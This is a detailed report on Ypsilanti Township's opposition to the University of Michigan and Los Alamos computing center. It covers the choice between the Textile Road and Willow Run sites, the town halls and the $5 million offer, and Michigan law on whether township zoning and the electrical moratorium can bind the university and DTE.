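Township officials could reply that the Willow Run land is already industrial and that an all-electric building would add little to the pollution there, but this would also weaken the pollution argument against Textile Road. U-M's early assessments also found that the contamination at Willow Run was stable only if left undisturbed. Construction could have spread it toward West Willow.

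U-M says it looked for power lines, utilities and enough land, not for a poor community. That may be true, but it does not fully answer the charge of environmental racism, because high-voltage lines and industrial districts are often in poorer places, and a search that starts with them is likely to end in one. The charge is more convincing as a criticism of that result than as a claim about what U-M intended.

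### Opposition anywhere in the township

On the afternoon of 18 March 2026, Kolb texted Stumbo that U-M had completed the purchase of the 124 acres. U-M said it had not made a final choice of site and was only keeping the property available, according to The University Record's *Site selection for supercomputing center ongoing as U-M purchases parcel* (2026). Thirteen days later, the township board gave up on relocation.

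On 31 March, after 19 public comments, the board unanimously adopted Resolution 2026-05, which declared "strong and unequivocal opposition" to a LANL facility anywhere in the township. *Ypsilanti Township Plans More Action Against Proposed Los Alamos Facility* (The Sun Times News, 2026) confirmed from the minutes that the resolution replaced the earlier support for Willow Run. At the August 2025 meeting, residents had already urged the board to fight data centers at every location, and Stan Eldridge, the township treasurer, had said he no longer wanted to find U-M another site in the township because he did not trust the university.

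U-M responded on 3 April that the resolution changed neither its timeline nor its review of the two sites. It continued to study Willow Run until July and still said the township had requested this. On 11 August it chose Textile Road. Township officials said they learned of the decision by text message moments before the announcement.

U-M's main objection to Willow Run is that it is a brownfield, land where contamination from earlier industry complicates new construction. On its project page, U-M also cites complex real estate issues. The state owns land there and the American Center for Mobility leases some of it, whereas U-M already owned the Textile Road site. U-M also says making Willow Run viable would have required local government support that "ultimately was not achievable."

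U-M needed more help from the township at Willow Run than at Textile Road, which explains the last reason even though the township had formally opposed Textile Road for a year. Redeveloping a brownfield often requires local officials to cooperate on matters such as cleanup plans and land transfers, while U-M could build on its own land without the township's approval.

Two of U-M's reasons for preferring Textile Road, power and zoning, do not explain its choice between the two sites. Textile Road is close to a main transmission line, but U-M had said in March that both sites met its technical requirements, and it told Dingell that the township had zoned both for light industry. The township's earlier approval of an Amazon warehouse is a better argument. U-M says the center would occupy less land than the warehouse and generate far less traffic, which makes it difficult for the township to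 insist that the land must remain natural. The township can answer that Amazon would have paid property tax and followed local rules, but then its objection is more about money and control than about the woods.

Resolution 2026-05 made it easier for U-M to reject Willow Run, though it probably did not decide the matter. U-M had already abandoned the site once before the township passed any resolution, and it completed the Textile Road purchase before the board changed its position. The contamination and ownership problems would have remained without the resolution. The township gave up the chance to trade its cooperation at Willow Run for conditions such as noise limits or payments in place of taxes.

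In return, the township gained a consistent position. It could make the environmental justice argument without recommending a site beside West Willow. It could also seek broad restrictions on utilities. The April pause on water service and the August electrical moratorium apply to facilities at both Textile Road and Willow Run, so the township could hardly have asked for either while inviting U-M to build at Willow Run.

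The township sent the resolution to county, state and federal officials, but in June Winters wrote that only Wilson had given the township the support it wanted.

### Dingell's letters and the town halls

Representative Dingell initially supported the project. In August 2025 she said it would bring prestige and permanent jobs, but U-M had to explain it better. She also said U-M would probably not build it in the township. A year later, when U-M chose Textile Road, she accused the university of "ignoring the pleas from residents that do not want this."

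Dingell's letters in the meantime mostly asked for information and public meetings. U-M had held its first open house on its own campus in September 2025, and in reply to her letter that December, Grasso promised a meeting in the township. On 24 June 2026 Dingell (2026) sent U-M and LANL 21 questions, with a deadline of 10 July. Her letter misdated the township's vote against the project to 16 June. The reply came on the day of the deadline and explained how the site grew to 144 acres. Dingell has no vote on the project, but her questions produced more information than the township's resolutions had.

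Dingell was not satisfied with the open houses. The day after U-M chose the site, she wrote that the town hall the university had scheduled for September must allow "genuine, two-way community dialogue" and admit every resident who wanted to attend (Dingell, 2026).

U-M held that town hall on 9 September with five of its own officials and one from DTE on the panel. Michigan Public, whose broadcast license U-M holds, reported that the crowd cursed and insulted the panel. When residents asked how much noise the center would make, the panelists said they did not know yet. Shalina Nicohl Rankin, a resident, asked whether anyone on the panel had the authority to stop the project. When she heard that only the regents did, she told U-M to bring them to the next meeting. U-M extended the event by an hour so that people waiting in line could speak.

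Kolb described U-M's approach to the community as "a dialogue" in CBS News' *Ypsilanti Township residents oppose University of Michigan data center plan*. The dialogue was limited, because U-M had chosen the site four weeks earlier and the panelists could neither cancel the project nor answer some basic questions about its effects.

The second town hall, on 1 October, was calmer but no more productive. Opponents rallied outside beforehand. WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township residents continue fight against U-M/Los Alamos center* (2026) calls the meeting a "carbon copy" of the first, although Michigan Public's *Less jeering, just as much emotion at second UM townhall* (2026) notes that people jeered less. Drew Smith, U-M's interim vice president of finance, said he would be willing to live next to the center. Stumbo received a standing ovation when she told the panel that the township did not want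 the center. She said she had already tried begging and would now fight, and that she would organize her own meeting, with both U-M officials and opponents on the panel.

The township held a panel discussion on 19 November, hours after the regents had approved the project 7 to 1 without requiring the township's consent. Nearly 400 people came to show their opposition. Paul Brown, the only regent to vote no, had earlier called for a halt because U-M had not engaged the community adequately. At the vote, he said U-M could find "a community that will consent," according to WEMU.

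### The $5 million offer

At the same regents' meeting, Grasso said U-M would set aside $5 million for community development in the township and work with local leaders to choose the projects. The sum is 0.4 percent of the center's cost, or about $90 per resident, and is less than the $6.7 million U-M paid for the land.

The township had rejected the idea before U-M named a sum. In the July letter, Grasso and Mason told Dingell that U-M had asked township officials to suggest partnerships and was waiting for a reply. Winters replied at a public meeting five days later, saying that the benefit the township wanted was for U-M "to get the hell out of Ypsilanti Township," as quoted in WXYZ's *Residents and officials push back on $1.25B University of Michigan data center*. After the regents' vote, he asked what the "going rate for clean air" was, as quoted in WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township vows to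 continue fight over U-M/Los Alamos computing center* (2026). Allnutt (2026) took the headline *‘We don't want your community benefits’* from the officials' response.

Some residents had been more open to a deal. When the regents approved the larger land purchase in June 2025, Monica Ross-Williams said that the center could bring jobs and that U-M should guarantee them in an enforceable community benefits agreement, according to WXYZ's *University of Michigan to build AI research facilities in Ypsilanti Township*. In such an agreement, a developer makes binding promises on matters such as local hiring, usually in return for community support. Grasso offered much less than that, a sum of money with the details to follow.

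The township was also in a poor position to negotiate a better offer. A developer that needs rezoning has a reason to pay for local support, but U-M did not need rezoning. The main thing the township could offer was to end its opposition, and accepting the money would have made it awkward to continue the moratorium or go to court. The risk of refusing is that U-M builds the center anyway and the township has no binding promises about noise, jobs or the cost of emergency services. The township may still receive the $5 million, because U-M announced it as part of the project's approval and did not publicly require the township to drop its opposition first.

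## Why township zoning does not bind the university

U-M did not have to bargain with the township because Michigan's constitution gives the regents control of the university, and most accounts of the dispute treat freedom from local zoning as part of that control. However, no Michigan appellate court appears to have decided whether a township's zoning ordinance binds U-M, and the state Supreme Court's reasoning about other public bodies partly supports the township. But a lawsuit could take years, and the township might lose. DTE has no constitutional protection of its own, so the substation was easier for the township to target than the building.

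### What the regents' independence covers

Under article VIII, section 5 of Michigan's constitution, the boards of U-M, Michigan State University and Wayne State University each have "general supervision" of their institution and control all spending from its funds. U-M's regents have held a version of this power since 1850. Each public university in Michigan has its own board, while North Carolina and Florida put theirs under a central board. Eric Lupher, president of the nonprofit Citizens Research Council of Michigan, says of the universities in Government Technology's *Michigan Revisits University Land Rights Over UM Data Center*: "They're part of state government, but they're not part of state government."

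Section 5 does not mention zoning or local government, but the universities' own association, the Michigan Association of State Universities, interprets it broadly. Its *Board Oversight of Fiscal, Personnel, and Operational Issues is Essential* (2025) lists facilities planning and zoning among the matters for governing boards and cites more than 150 years of court decisions in support of their authority.

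State lawyers and judges have been more cautious. The Michigan Attorney General concluded in one opinion that universities' autonomy mainly concerns education and finance and does not exempt them from state law. Another Attorney General opinion gives examples. In 1973 the state Supreme Court held that U-M's employees could organize under the state's labor law for public workers. In 1997 it held that Western Michigan University had to follow the state's wage law when it built a student recreation center.

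Universities have also won some of these cases. A dissenting opinion from the Michigan Courts (2017) describes a dispute over whether Michigan State's presidential search had to comply with the Open Meetings Act. The Supreme Court applied the act to the trustees' formal vote but not to the search committee.

The courts have let universities choose their presidents in their own way, but not set their own terms for construction workers' pay. A computing center raises both kinds of question. The regents can reasonably claim the decision to build one as theirs, because it concerns research and spending. The noise of its cooling equipment and its distance from the nearest houses have much less to do with education.

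Giella (2026) reports in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* that U-M is in practice exempt from local zoning and building rules and pays no property tax. Truthout reports that U-M is also exempt from sales tax. The property tax exemption has a separate legal basis, so a court ruling that zoning applied to U-M would not put the Textile Road site back on the tax roll.

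Legislators have also proposed changing the tax rule. LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* lists House Bill 5776, introduced on 14 April 2026, which would deny the property tax exemption to a public university's facility "if used solely to operate a data center." U-M, which denies that the center is a data center, could also argue that the facility would not be used solely as one because the complex would include academic research space.

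The exemption from building permits could also weaken laws aimed at data centers in general. The State Bar of Michigan's *Legislation Introduced June 23–25, 2026* (2026) includes a bill that would require an acoustic engineer's report before a data center could get a building permit. Noise is one of the neighbors' main concerns, but the bill would do little to address it at the university's computing center because the university does not need the permit.

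### How courts decide whether zoning applies

The test for whether local zoning binds a public body comes from the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dearden v. City of Detroit* (1978). In 1970 the Archdiocese of Detroit leased a former convent to the state Department of Corrections, which used it to house prisoners during the last 90 days of their sentences. The city's zoning allowed only two-family homes there, and the city refused permission for the new use.

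Courts in other states had used several simple tests in such cases. Some held that a state agency shares the state's sovereignty and is therefore immune from local zoning. Others asked whether the activity was governmental or commercial, or whether the agency had the power of eminent domain. The Michigan justices found these tests unsatisfactory and asked instead what the legislature had intended. They held that the corrections department was immune because the law establishing it gave it "exclusive jurisdiction" over penal institutions. They worried that otherwise one community after another could keep prisons out.

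In *Burt Township v. Department of Natural Resources* (1999), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that township zoning applied to a boat launch the department wanted to build on Burt Lake, with room for 50 vehicles and trailers. The department had argued that local zoning did not apply to a state agency. The court said that state agencies had no inherent immunity and that the department had to show that the legislature clearly intended to exempt it. The law gave the department "power and jurisdiction" over public land and required it to provide recreational facilities, but the court found that this did not show such an intent. The majority said the legislature had to make clear that the agency's authority was exclusive, though it did not have to use any special words.

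The majority also reasoned that legislators knew how to write an exemption when they wanted one, because the township zoning law expressly exempted oil and gas wells. It further relied on a provision of the state constitution that requires courts to interpret laws about townships liberally in the townships' favor. Ypsilanti Township could use both arguments against U-M.

Michigan State University Extension's *State preemption and local zoning authority in Michigan* reduces the test to three steps. A court first looks for explicit words giving the state exclusive jurisdiction. If it finds none, it looks for other language that clearly shows the same intent. If it finds neither, local zoning applies. The court does not consider the merits of the project or the neighbors' objections.

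The case closest to U-M's position is the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Marquette County v. Board of Control of Northern Michigan University* (1981), though it concerned the State Construction Code, not zoning. The county had tried to stop work on dormitories until the university complied with the code. The court began with the rule that such a law does not bind the state unless the legislature very clearly meant it to. It then relied on a statute that allowed Northern Michigan and other regional universities to build residence halls and other educational buildings with the legislature's approval. In the court's view, that statute gave the universities "a kind of exclusive jurisdiction over the construction of campus buildings."

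*Marquette County* is weaker support for U-M than it first appears. The court relied on a statute for regional universities that does not cover U-M, and it left open whether constitutional autonomy alone would have protected the details of dormitory construction. The dormitories were also on campus and for students. In *Burt Township*, the Supreme Court later took the opposite starting point by requiring the agency to prove its immunity, and it expressly declined to say whether *Marquette County* was right. Michigan's court rules do not require later appeals panels to follow Court of Appeals decisions from before November 1990.

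### Applying the test to U-M

U-M's own statute contains no zoning exemption. Michigan State University Extension's *Restrictions on Zoning Authority* (2002), a guide for local officials last revised in March 2026, lists "certain public universities" among the bodies that zoning cannot regulate. For U-M, it cites the constitution and section 5 of an 1851 act. That section, reproduced in the Michigan Legislature's *University of Michigan*, allows the regents to make rules for the university, elect a president and set professors' salaries, but it does not mention land or buildings.

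Another part of the act puts the regents in charge of governing the university. This language is general, much like the "power and jurisdiction" wording that did not exempt the boat launch from township zoning. If U-M were an ordinary state agency, it would probably lose under the test in *Burt Township*.

U-M's better argument is constitutional. A township has only the zoning power that the legislature gives it, and the legislature cannot give away authority that the constitution reserves to the regents. If choosing where to put a research building is part of supervising the university, it does not matter what legislators intended when they wrote the zoning law. The natural resources department could not make this argument because its powers came from ordinary statutes.

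The township can reply that supervising a university does not include overriding other governments' land-use rules. The wage case supports this argument because the justices applied a general law to a university's construction project even though the law affected how the university spent its money. U-M can answer that a wage law raises the cost of a building, whereas a zoning board can refuse to allow it.

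Both arguments are reasonable, and a court might accept part of each. It could hold that a township cannot forbid U-M to build a research facility but can enforce ordinary rules on noise, lighting or distance from the property line. The trial judge in *Burt Township* similarly held that the township could not prevent the boat launch but that the state had to comply with the zoning ordinance in building it. The higher courts upheld his decision.

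### Is a building for Los Alamos a university use?

Winters has a narrower argument that could succeed even if U-M's own buildings are exempt. After the regents' vote in November 2026, he told WEMU that the township could challenge the zoning exemption because 90 percent of the project is for LANL. "First and foremost, this is not a university project," he told Truthout. At the township's panel discussion that evening, he said U-M had "gone far afield" with its constitutional autonomy, according to *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026).

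State law gives some support for limiting the regents to university purposes. The 1851 act lets them use the interest on the university's original endowment for buildings "necessary for the uses of the university." *Regents of University; Holding of Property*, an 1895 law, lets them hold donated land in trust for any purpose "not inconsistent with the objects and purposes of the university." Neither law directly governs the Textile Road site, which U-M bought and plans to build on with other money, and neither makes a zoning exemption depend on how U-M uses a building. They help the township mainly as evidence that the legislature gave the regents property powers for the sake of the university.

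The township's best precedent is the Michigan Court of Appeals' *City of Detroit v. Volunteers of America* (1988). Volunteers of America, a charity, ran a halfway house for offenders in a former factory under contracts with the state corrections department and Wayne County. It claimed the immunity that the department had won in *Dearden*. The court rejected the claim because *Dearden* had depended on the department's "real, continuing, working and active participation" in the facility, whereas an independent contractor ran this one. In a similar dispute over a state-funded program for probationers, the Michigan Court of Appeals (1989) again noted that the department itself was to run the center in *Dearden*.

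These cases suggest that immunity depends on who runs a facility, and LANL would run most of this one. The justices in *Dearden* also observed that zoning regulates how people use land, not who owns it. That observation helped the archdiocese, a private landlord whose tenant was immune. The township would use the same observation to argue that an immune landlord cannot pass its immunity to a tenant that has none.

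The comparison is inexact. Volunteers of America owned its building and had agreed in its county contract to obey local ordinances, and the judges relied partly on that agreement. U-M would also be far more involved in the computing center than the corrections department was in the Detroit halfway house. It would own the center, arrange most of the money, build it and use part of it.

U-M responds to the 90 percent argument by saying that working with LANL serves its own research and teaching, as Ceccio told the September town hall. The university's legal purpose is broad enough to support this claim. Under the 1851 act, U-M exists to give the state's inhabitants the means of acquiring knowledge of "literature, science and arts," and computational physics is a science. U-M could also argue that a share of computing time is a poor measure of what it gains from the partnership.

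Classified work is the hardest part of the project to defend in this way. Students could not read the results, and most faculty members could not enter the rooms. A separate, locked computer for weapons data is harder to describe as a university facility than a shared computer that U-M researchers used every day, even if LANL used most of the shared computer's time.

To decide the question, a court would need at least the main terms of the agreement between U-M and LANL. It would consider who controlled the federal facility day to day, how many U-M researchers and students could work there, and what the university received apart from rent. If the two facilities could operate separately, the court could treat the academic one as exempt and the federal one as subject to zoning.

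Much of this evidence does not exist yet. LANL says that terms and funding still require separate agreements, so U-M could argue that a lawsuit is premature. U-M could also negotiate a larger role for itself in those agreements, such as joint management or guaranteed places for its researchers, which might weaken the township's case.

Winning would not necessarily stop the center either. In August 2025 the township's ordinance still allowed private data centers on this land. Officials said in January 2026 that the light industrial designation did not cover the industrial needs of a data center, according to Government Technology. U-M would dispute that. It could also rely on a state zoning rule, described by Michigan State University Extension, that bars a community from completely excluding a lawful land use if there is a demonstrated need for it and the community has a suitable place for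 it.

A victory would give the township a formal review and probably some enforceable conditions. But the boat launch dispute took about four years from the start of construction to the Supreme Court's decision, and the court noted that the legislature had already changed the law to undo three similar rulings. The township would need a court order to stop construction in the meantime.

### Whether a federal tenant would have immunity of its own

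If U-M's exemption did not cover LANL's part of the building, the federal government might claim immunity under the US Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over state and local law. Michigan's test of legislative intent would not settle that claim.

Michigan State University Extension explains that local governments cannot regulate federal activities on federal land, although federal officials must consider zoning rules and follow them as far as feasible. Local governments can, however, regulate privately owned buildings that the federal government leases. The computing center fits neither description because a state university would own it. Renting space there to a federal agency would probably not exempt the whole building from township zoning.

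The guide also says that zoning cannot regulate military facilities. LANL does weapons research for a civilian department, and its Michigan computers would be in a university building. It is not clear that the building would count as a military facility.

A private company, Triad National Security, runs LANL under contract to NNSA. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the US Supreme Court said that a federally owned facility doing federal work is protected from direct state regulation even if a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly allows the regulation. The Textile Road building would not be federally owned, so that protection would not automatically apply. The tenant would have a stronger claim to immunity if NNSA signed the lease than if Triad did.

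NNSA could still argue that the township was obstructing federal work. It would have a better chance against an outright ban than against a noise limit that applied to every industrial building. But this argument would be awkward for U-M, because emphasizing the building's federal function would support Winters' claim that it is not a university project.

The federal government could avoid the problem by buying the site or the federal part of the complex, because local zoning would not bind it on its own land. That would require money NNSA has not budgeted. The center is attractive to LANL because U-M pays most of the initial cost, and a purchase would end that arrangement.

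### The bills of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, three Democratic members of the Michigan House announced legislation to make U-M follow local zoning. Michigan House Democrats' *Ann Arbor, Ypsilanti Lawmakers Introduce Legislation to End University of Michigan’s Unilateral* (2026) describes a proposed constitutional amendment and two bills. Wilson introduced the amendment, House Joint Resolution X. Jason Morgan and Morgan Foreman of Ann Arbor introduced House Bills 6120 and 6121, which would change the state zoning law and the 1851 act.

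Morgan was also reacting to purchases in Ann Arbor. In May, U-M had announced that it would buy the 140-acre Concordia University campus for $60 million. He told the Ann Arbor Observer (*Seeking a Check on U-M's Expansion*) that this happened without public notice while the city had a serious housing shortage.

None of the three measures would affect the computing center, although Wilson presented them as a response to it. They would apply only to land U-M acquires in the future, and U-M already owns the Textile Road site. The sponsors' announcement gives the cutoff as "after 2027," while MLive's *Lawmakers aim to force University of Michigan to follow local zoning rules* (2026) gives it as 1 January 2027, so the two sources differ on whether land bought during 2027 would be covered.

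The measures had made little visible progress by late November, when Giella mentioned only that they had been introduced. Any measures the legislature does not pass by the end of 2026 will expire with the two-year session, and members would have to reintroduce them.

The amendment faces the higher barrier because it needs two-thirds of both the House and the Senate, and then a majority of the state's voters. On 3 June the House voted 52–54 on a different amendment, which would have had members of the U-M, Michigan State and Wayne State boards appointed instead of elected (MIRS, *House Fails To Pass Resolution Changing Way University Boards Are Selected*, 2026). It needed 74 votes, two-thirds of the 110-seat House. The vote shows how hard it is to change the universities' constitutional position, though not how members would divide on zoning. Unless legislators called a special election, a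 new proposal would probably not reach voters before November 2028, about a year after construction of the center is due to begin.

House Bills 6120 and 6121 would need only ordinary majorities and the governor's signature, but U-M could challenge them as violations of its autonomy. Lupher thinks the state could pass such a law. He told Government Technology that universities already follow laws on food safety, employment and discrimination, and that he did not see why land use should be different. The Michigan Attorney General has written that the legislature may not interfere with how universities operate and allocate their funds, but also that universities cannot use their autonomy to defeat clearly established public policy. The second principle comes from *Regents of University v. State* (1988), a Michigan Court of Appeals case in which U-M challenged a state law restricting its investments.

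No court has ruled on a Michigan statute like the one proposed. The bills would be easiest to defend if local governments used them to hold U-M to the same safety, noise and drainage standards as other builders. They would be harder to defend if a township used them to reject a laboratory or classroom building because it disapproved of the research inside. The sponsors may have recognized this risk, since amending the constitution would remove most of it.

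Wilson told WEMU's *Washtenaw County legislators look to rein in University of Michigan land purchases* (2026) that U-M should have no trouble with local governments if it has a good plan. That is hard to believe when his own township's board opposes the center on any site. U-M could argue that, like the corrections department in *Dearden*, it needs the exemption to keep local opposition from blocking a statewide institution. Supporters of the bills can answer that some community had to accept the department's halfway house, whereas U-M chose to pursue a center mainly for a federal laboratory.

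## How the electrical moratorium was written and passed

The township board had good reason to aim the electrical moratorium at DTE, and it kept the wording general enough to defend. The moratorium's weakest part is its legal form, because the board passed it by resolution. In 2018 a federal judge in Michigan voided another township's moratorium because that board had also acted by resolution.

### What the resolution covers

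The resolution pauses "major electric utility infrastructure," a phrase quoted by 404 Media. Bridge Michigan, which reported on the proposal the day before the vote, quotes the board's underlying finding that existing regulations "do not comprehensively address the land-use impacts" of building or substantially expanding high-capacity substations, switching stations, transformer yards and transmission facilities. A switching station connects high-voltage lines and routes power between them without changing the voltage. Transmission facilities include the lines and their towers.

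The list goes beyond substations because the center may, according to Bridge Michigan, also require new corridors for transmission lines, more towers and wider utility easements, which are rights to run equipment across someone else's land. The finding also includes "substantial expansion," which could stop DTE from enlarging an existing facility instead of building a new one, but WEMU describes the moratorium itself as covering only new infrastructure. The difference does not affect the Textile Road substation, which would be new.

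The quoted passages do not define "major" by voltage, acreage or power. A substation able to deliver 110 MW is major by any reasonable definition, but people might dispute whether a smaller one for a factory or hospital is.

Most of the planned study covers ordinary zoning subjects related to location. The township would examine the amount of land a facility takes up, along with its screening, noise and lighting. Bridge Michigan reports that it could also consider emergency access, construction work, the distance to homes and public open space, and how well a facility fits with existing and planned development. 404 Media reports that the board also asked the power companies to study noise and the effect on existing customers. Winters told Bridge Michigan that the measure is not meant to address electricity rates or matters before the MPSC, which is hard to reconcile with studying the effect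 on customers unless the board was thinking of reliability. Winters had good reason to leave rates out, because the state regulates them.

Neither outlet mentions an exception for urgent work, a way for DTE to request a waiver, or a way for the township to extend the pause. Some other Michigan moratoriums have such provisions. Sylvan Township (2026), also in Washtenaw County, adopted a 180-day pause on data centers that ends early if new rules take effect first, and its board can extend the pause by resolution. Nearby Lodi Township set up an appeal process. Even without an extension clause, Ypsilanti Township's board could vote again in February, but a lack of a waiver process could weaken its position in court.

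### Why the board aimed at DTE

A typical data center moratorium stops local officials from accepting or processing applications, which U-M does not have to submit. But the center depends on DTE for power, and DTE lacks U-M's constitutional protection. Winters told Bridge Michigan that the township "has a say-so" on how electricity reaches the site, although state utility law may limit the township's authority.

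Five months earlier, residents had suggested targeting the project's electrical infrastructure. The City of Ypsilanti adopted a data center moratorium on 3 March 2026. The next day, a letter on the campaign website Action Network, *Ypsi Township needs a moratorium like Ypsi City*, urged the township to do the same. If the board could not regulate U-M, the letter said, "you can deny DTE the permits to build the infrastructure UM needs."

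The letter was written on the assumption that DTE needed township permits. Stumbo explained the vote by saying that the township needed ordinances requiring electric companies to go through a process, which suggests that the existing requirements were limited. That would explain why the board paused construction instead of waiting for an application it could reject.

U-M owns the 20 acres where the substation would stand, and it could argue that its zoning exemption covers whatever DTE builds there. The township could respond by citing the Volunteers of America case, in which the judges refused to extend a state department's immunity to an independent contractor. DTE would be acting as a regulated utility serving a customer, so it would be hard to describe as part of the university.

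### Why the wording does not name the project

The passage of the moratorium that 404 Media quotes applies to infrastructure for "new high-energy-demand land uses" of many kinds and does not mention U-M or LANL, though 404 Media calls the moratorium "narrowly focused."

Critics can object that a rule aimed at one project punishes an unpopular owner instead of regulating a kind of land use. The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires at least a rational reason for treating one owner differently from others in the same position. In a case from Frankenmuth, Michigan, a federal appeals court found enough factual dispute to let a landowner pursue an equal protection claim against a zoning ordinance that followed a moratorium. DTE, a private company, could bring such a claim more easily than U-M, which is part of the state. U-M has already called the water moratorium "discriminatory"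 and threatened legal action, according to 404 Media.

The general wording lets the township say it would treat a car factory with the same power demand the same way. But the phrase "high-performance computational centers" is very close to U-M's own description of its project, and the board acted a week after U-M announced the site. At the meeting, the board projected a large stock photograph of a substation behind its members. Stumbo used it to criticize U-M's communication with the township, which she said "speaks to the lack of respect." Winters had described the measure to Bridge Michigan as "another tool that we're going to use." DTE's lawyers could quote these remarks to argue that the planning study was a pretext.

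They might not succeed. Local governments often discover gaps in their rules when someone proposes a large project, and it is reasonable to look for gaps when the project is a 110 MW substation near houses. The township could best show good faith by adopting rules and applying them to every large substation.

The broad wording could also delay a manufacturer that the township would welcome. That company would have a stronger complaint than U-M because nobody had objected to its plans.

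### Resolution or ordinance

An ordinance is a local law, while a resolution is a formal decision that a board can usually make in a single vote. *MCL 42.20* (1947), a Michigan statute, lets a charter township legislate in either form, but zoning changes follow a separate procedure. The planning commission first holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation. The *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) then lets the township board hold another hearing before it votes. Afterward, the township must publish a notice, and voters can petition for a referendum. This procedure does not fit into the week between U-M's announcement and the moratorium vote.

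No Michigan statute authorizes local moratoriums in general or explains how to adopt one, according to Michigan State University's *A zoning moratorium should only be done with caution*. Townships therefore have to rely on court decisions, which conflict.

The court decision most damaging to Ypsilanti Township is *Tuscola Wind III, LLC v. Ellington Township et al* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. A wind company wanted to build 55 turbines, 19 of them in Ellington Township. In April 2016 the township board imposed a 120-day moratorium, which ended after the planning commission recommended no changes to the wind rules. The company then applied for a permit and paid $65,000 into an account for the township's consultants. That November, voters elected four new members to the five-member board. The company said all four belonged to a group that opposed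 the project. The new board quickly adopted a 12-month moratorium by resolution, with an option to renew.

Judge Thomas Ludington declared the second moratorium void for two reasons. First, it regulated land use, so the board should have followed the state's zoning procedure. The township argued that it had only paused permits and left its zoning ordinance unchanged. Ludington replied that the board had to consider wind project applications before the pause but not during it. Only its time limit distinguished the moratorium from a repeal of the wind rules.

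His second reason was legislative equivalency, the doctrine that a local government can change or suspend an ordinance only by passing another ordinance. The doctrine would have invalidated the moratorium even if the township had used its general power to protect public health and safety instead of its zoning power. Ludington relied partly on a 1971 Michigan Supreme Court decision, which held that the difference between ordinances and resolutions "lies in the nature of the act, not its impact."

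The Michigan Court of Appeals had reached the opposite result in 2009 in a case from Orion, another charter township. Orion's board had used a resolution to pause development applications in one area for 120 days and later added 180 more. The judges considered this a short-term deferral that did not require an ordinance. They also noted that applicants could ask for a waiver and receive a hearing. Ludington gave the decision little weight because it was unpublished and therefore not binding, and because the judges had not dealt directly with the older cases on suspending ordinances.

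| | Orion Township | Ellington Township | Ypsilanti Township |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Resolution | Resolution | Resolution |
| Length | 120 days, then 180 more | 12 months, renewable, after an earlier 120 days | 180 days |
| Waivers | Yes | No | None reported |
| Outcome in court | Upheld, 2009 | Void, 2018 | No ruling |

Ypsilanti Township's pause is similar in length to Orion's, but under Ludington's reasoning a short pause has the same defect as a long one if it suspends an ordinance. His ruling does not bind Michigan's courts, because a federal judge applying state law predicts what the state's highest court would decide. A later Michigan Court of Appeals case, *Sandstone Creek Solar, LLC v Township of Benton* (2021), left the question open. A solar developer had challenged a township moratorium on new permits, and the trial judge dismissed that claim without giving the developer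 notice, so the appeals court sent it back without deciding whether the moratorium was lawful.

*Sandstone Creek* also describes the one formal stopgap that state law provides, an interim zoning ordinance. It lasts up to a year, and the local government can renew it for up to two more years. But it is meant for a community preparing its first zoning ordinance, and Ypsilanti Township already has one.

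If the township's zoning ordinance now requires DTE to apply for approval of a substation, the moratorium suspends that process, as Ellington's did. If the ordinance requires nothing, the resolution creates a new prohibition, which looks even more like new law. In that case, the township could cite *Heritage Hill*, a 1973 case in which the Michigan Court of Appeals accepted a pause on building permits in part of Grand Rapids because it left the zoning ordinance unchanged. But Grand Rapids had imposed the pause by amending its building code, while Ypsilanti Township only passed a resolution.

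An ordinance would have been safer in either situation. The board could have passed the resolution in August for speed and begun work on an ordinance at the same meeting. Lodi and Waterford townships both used an ordinance and a resolution for their data center moratoriums.

The defect may matter little during the first 180 days. Michigan State University repeats an old joke that a moratorium should be shorter than the time it takes a lawsuit to reach court. The wind company sued Ellington Township on 31 March 2017 and won this ruling almost a year later, on 13 March 2018. DTE could ask a judge for a faster temporary order, but it would have to show that waiting caused serious harm, and construction of the center is not due to begin until late 2027. Even a victory might only return DTE to the existing rules. Ludington ordered no deadline for the wind application because Ellington's ordinance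 did not contain one.

### How long a pause can last, and for what purpose

The leading federal case on how long a moratorium can last is *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), in which the US Supreme Court considered a 32-month halt to development around Lake Tahoe. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and landowners argued that even a temporary ban on all building was automatically a taking. The Court disagreed and said that whether a temporary ban was a taking depended on the circumstances.

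Ypsilanti Township's pause is less than a fifth as long as the one at Lake Tahoe. DTE would also have trouble claiming it had lost its property, since U-M owns the substation site and can use it for something else in the meantime. But *Tahoe-Sierra* doesn't settle whether the township used the right form, and a moratorium short enough for the federal Constitution can still be void under Michigan law. Ludington made this distinction when Ellington Township cited *Tahoe-Sierra*.

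Michigan courts also expect a moratorium to be adopted in good faith and kept reasonably short. Michigan State University advises local governments to set start and end dates, keep the subject narrow, and include findings of fact that show a direct and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. It expects courts to be skeptical of anything longer than a year. Ypsilanti Township set its moratorium at 180 days, which Winters told LeClaire was "a reasonable amount of time" to check the land-use rules.

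The township has a harder time showing an immediate threat. A gap in its regulations is a good reason to write new ones, but DTE won't need to build the substation for a year or more, so there is no emergency. The township can answer that it should write the rules before DTE orders equipment and finishes its design. A court that wanted evidence of urgency might not find that enough.

The nearest Michigan precedent involving a utility service is *BPA II v. Harrison Township* (1977), in which the Court of Appeals did not object to a brief moratorium on all sewer connections. Sewers are usually a local public service with limited capacity, so a local government has reason to control new connections. Ypsilanti Township does not run the electric grid, so the case is a weaker precedent for stopping DTE.

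### Michigan's other moratoriums

According to Michigan Public's *Data center restrictions pass in Saginaw Township and Romulus*, its journalists counted as many as 52 townships and cities with data center moratoriums in July 2026, and more have followed. An earlier online inventory, *Michigan Moratoria* (2026), has 34 entries as of April, including a few proposals. Of the 23 adopted moratoriums with a fixed length, 11 were for six months or 180 days and nine were for a year. At least nine local governments acted by resolution alone, so Ypsilanti Township's use of a resolution alone was common, even if it was risky.

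The moratorium's target was uncommon. No entry in the inventory targets substations or power lines. The closest is the water moratorium, which the local utility authority, YCUA, adopted at the township's request.

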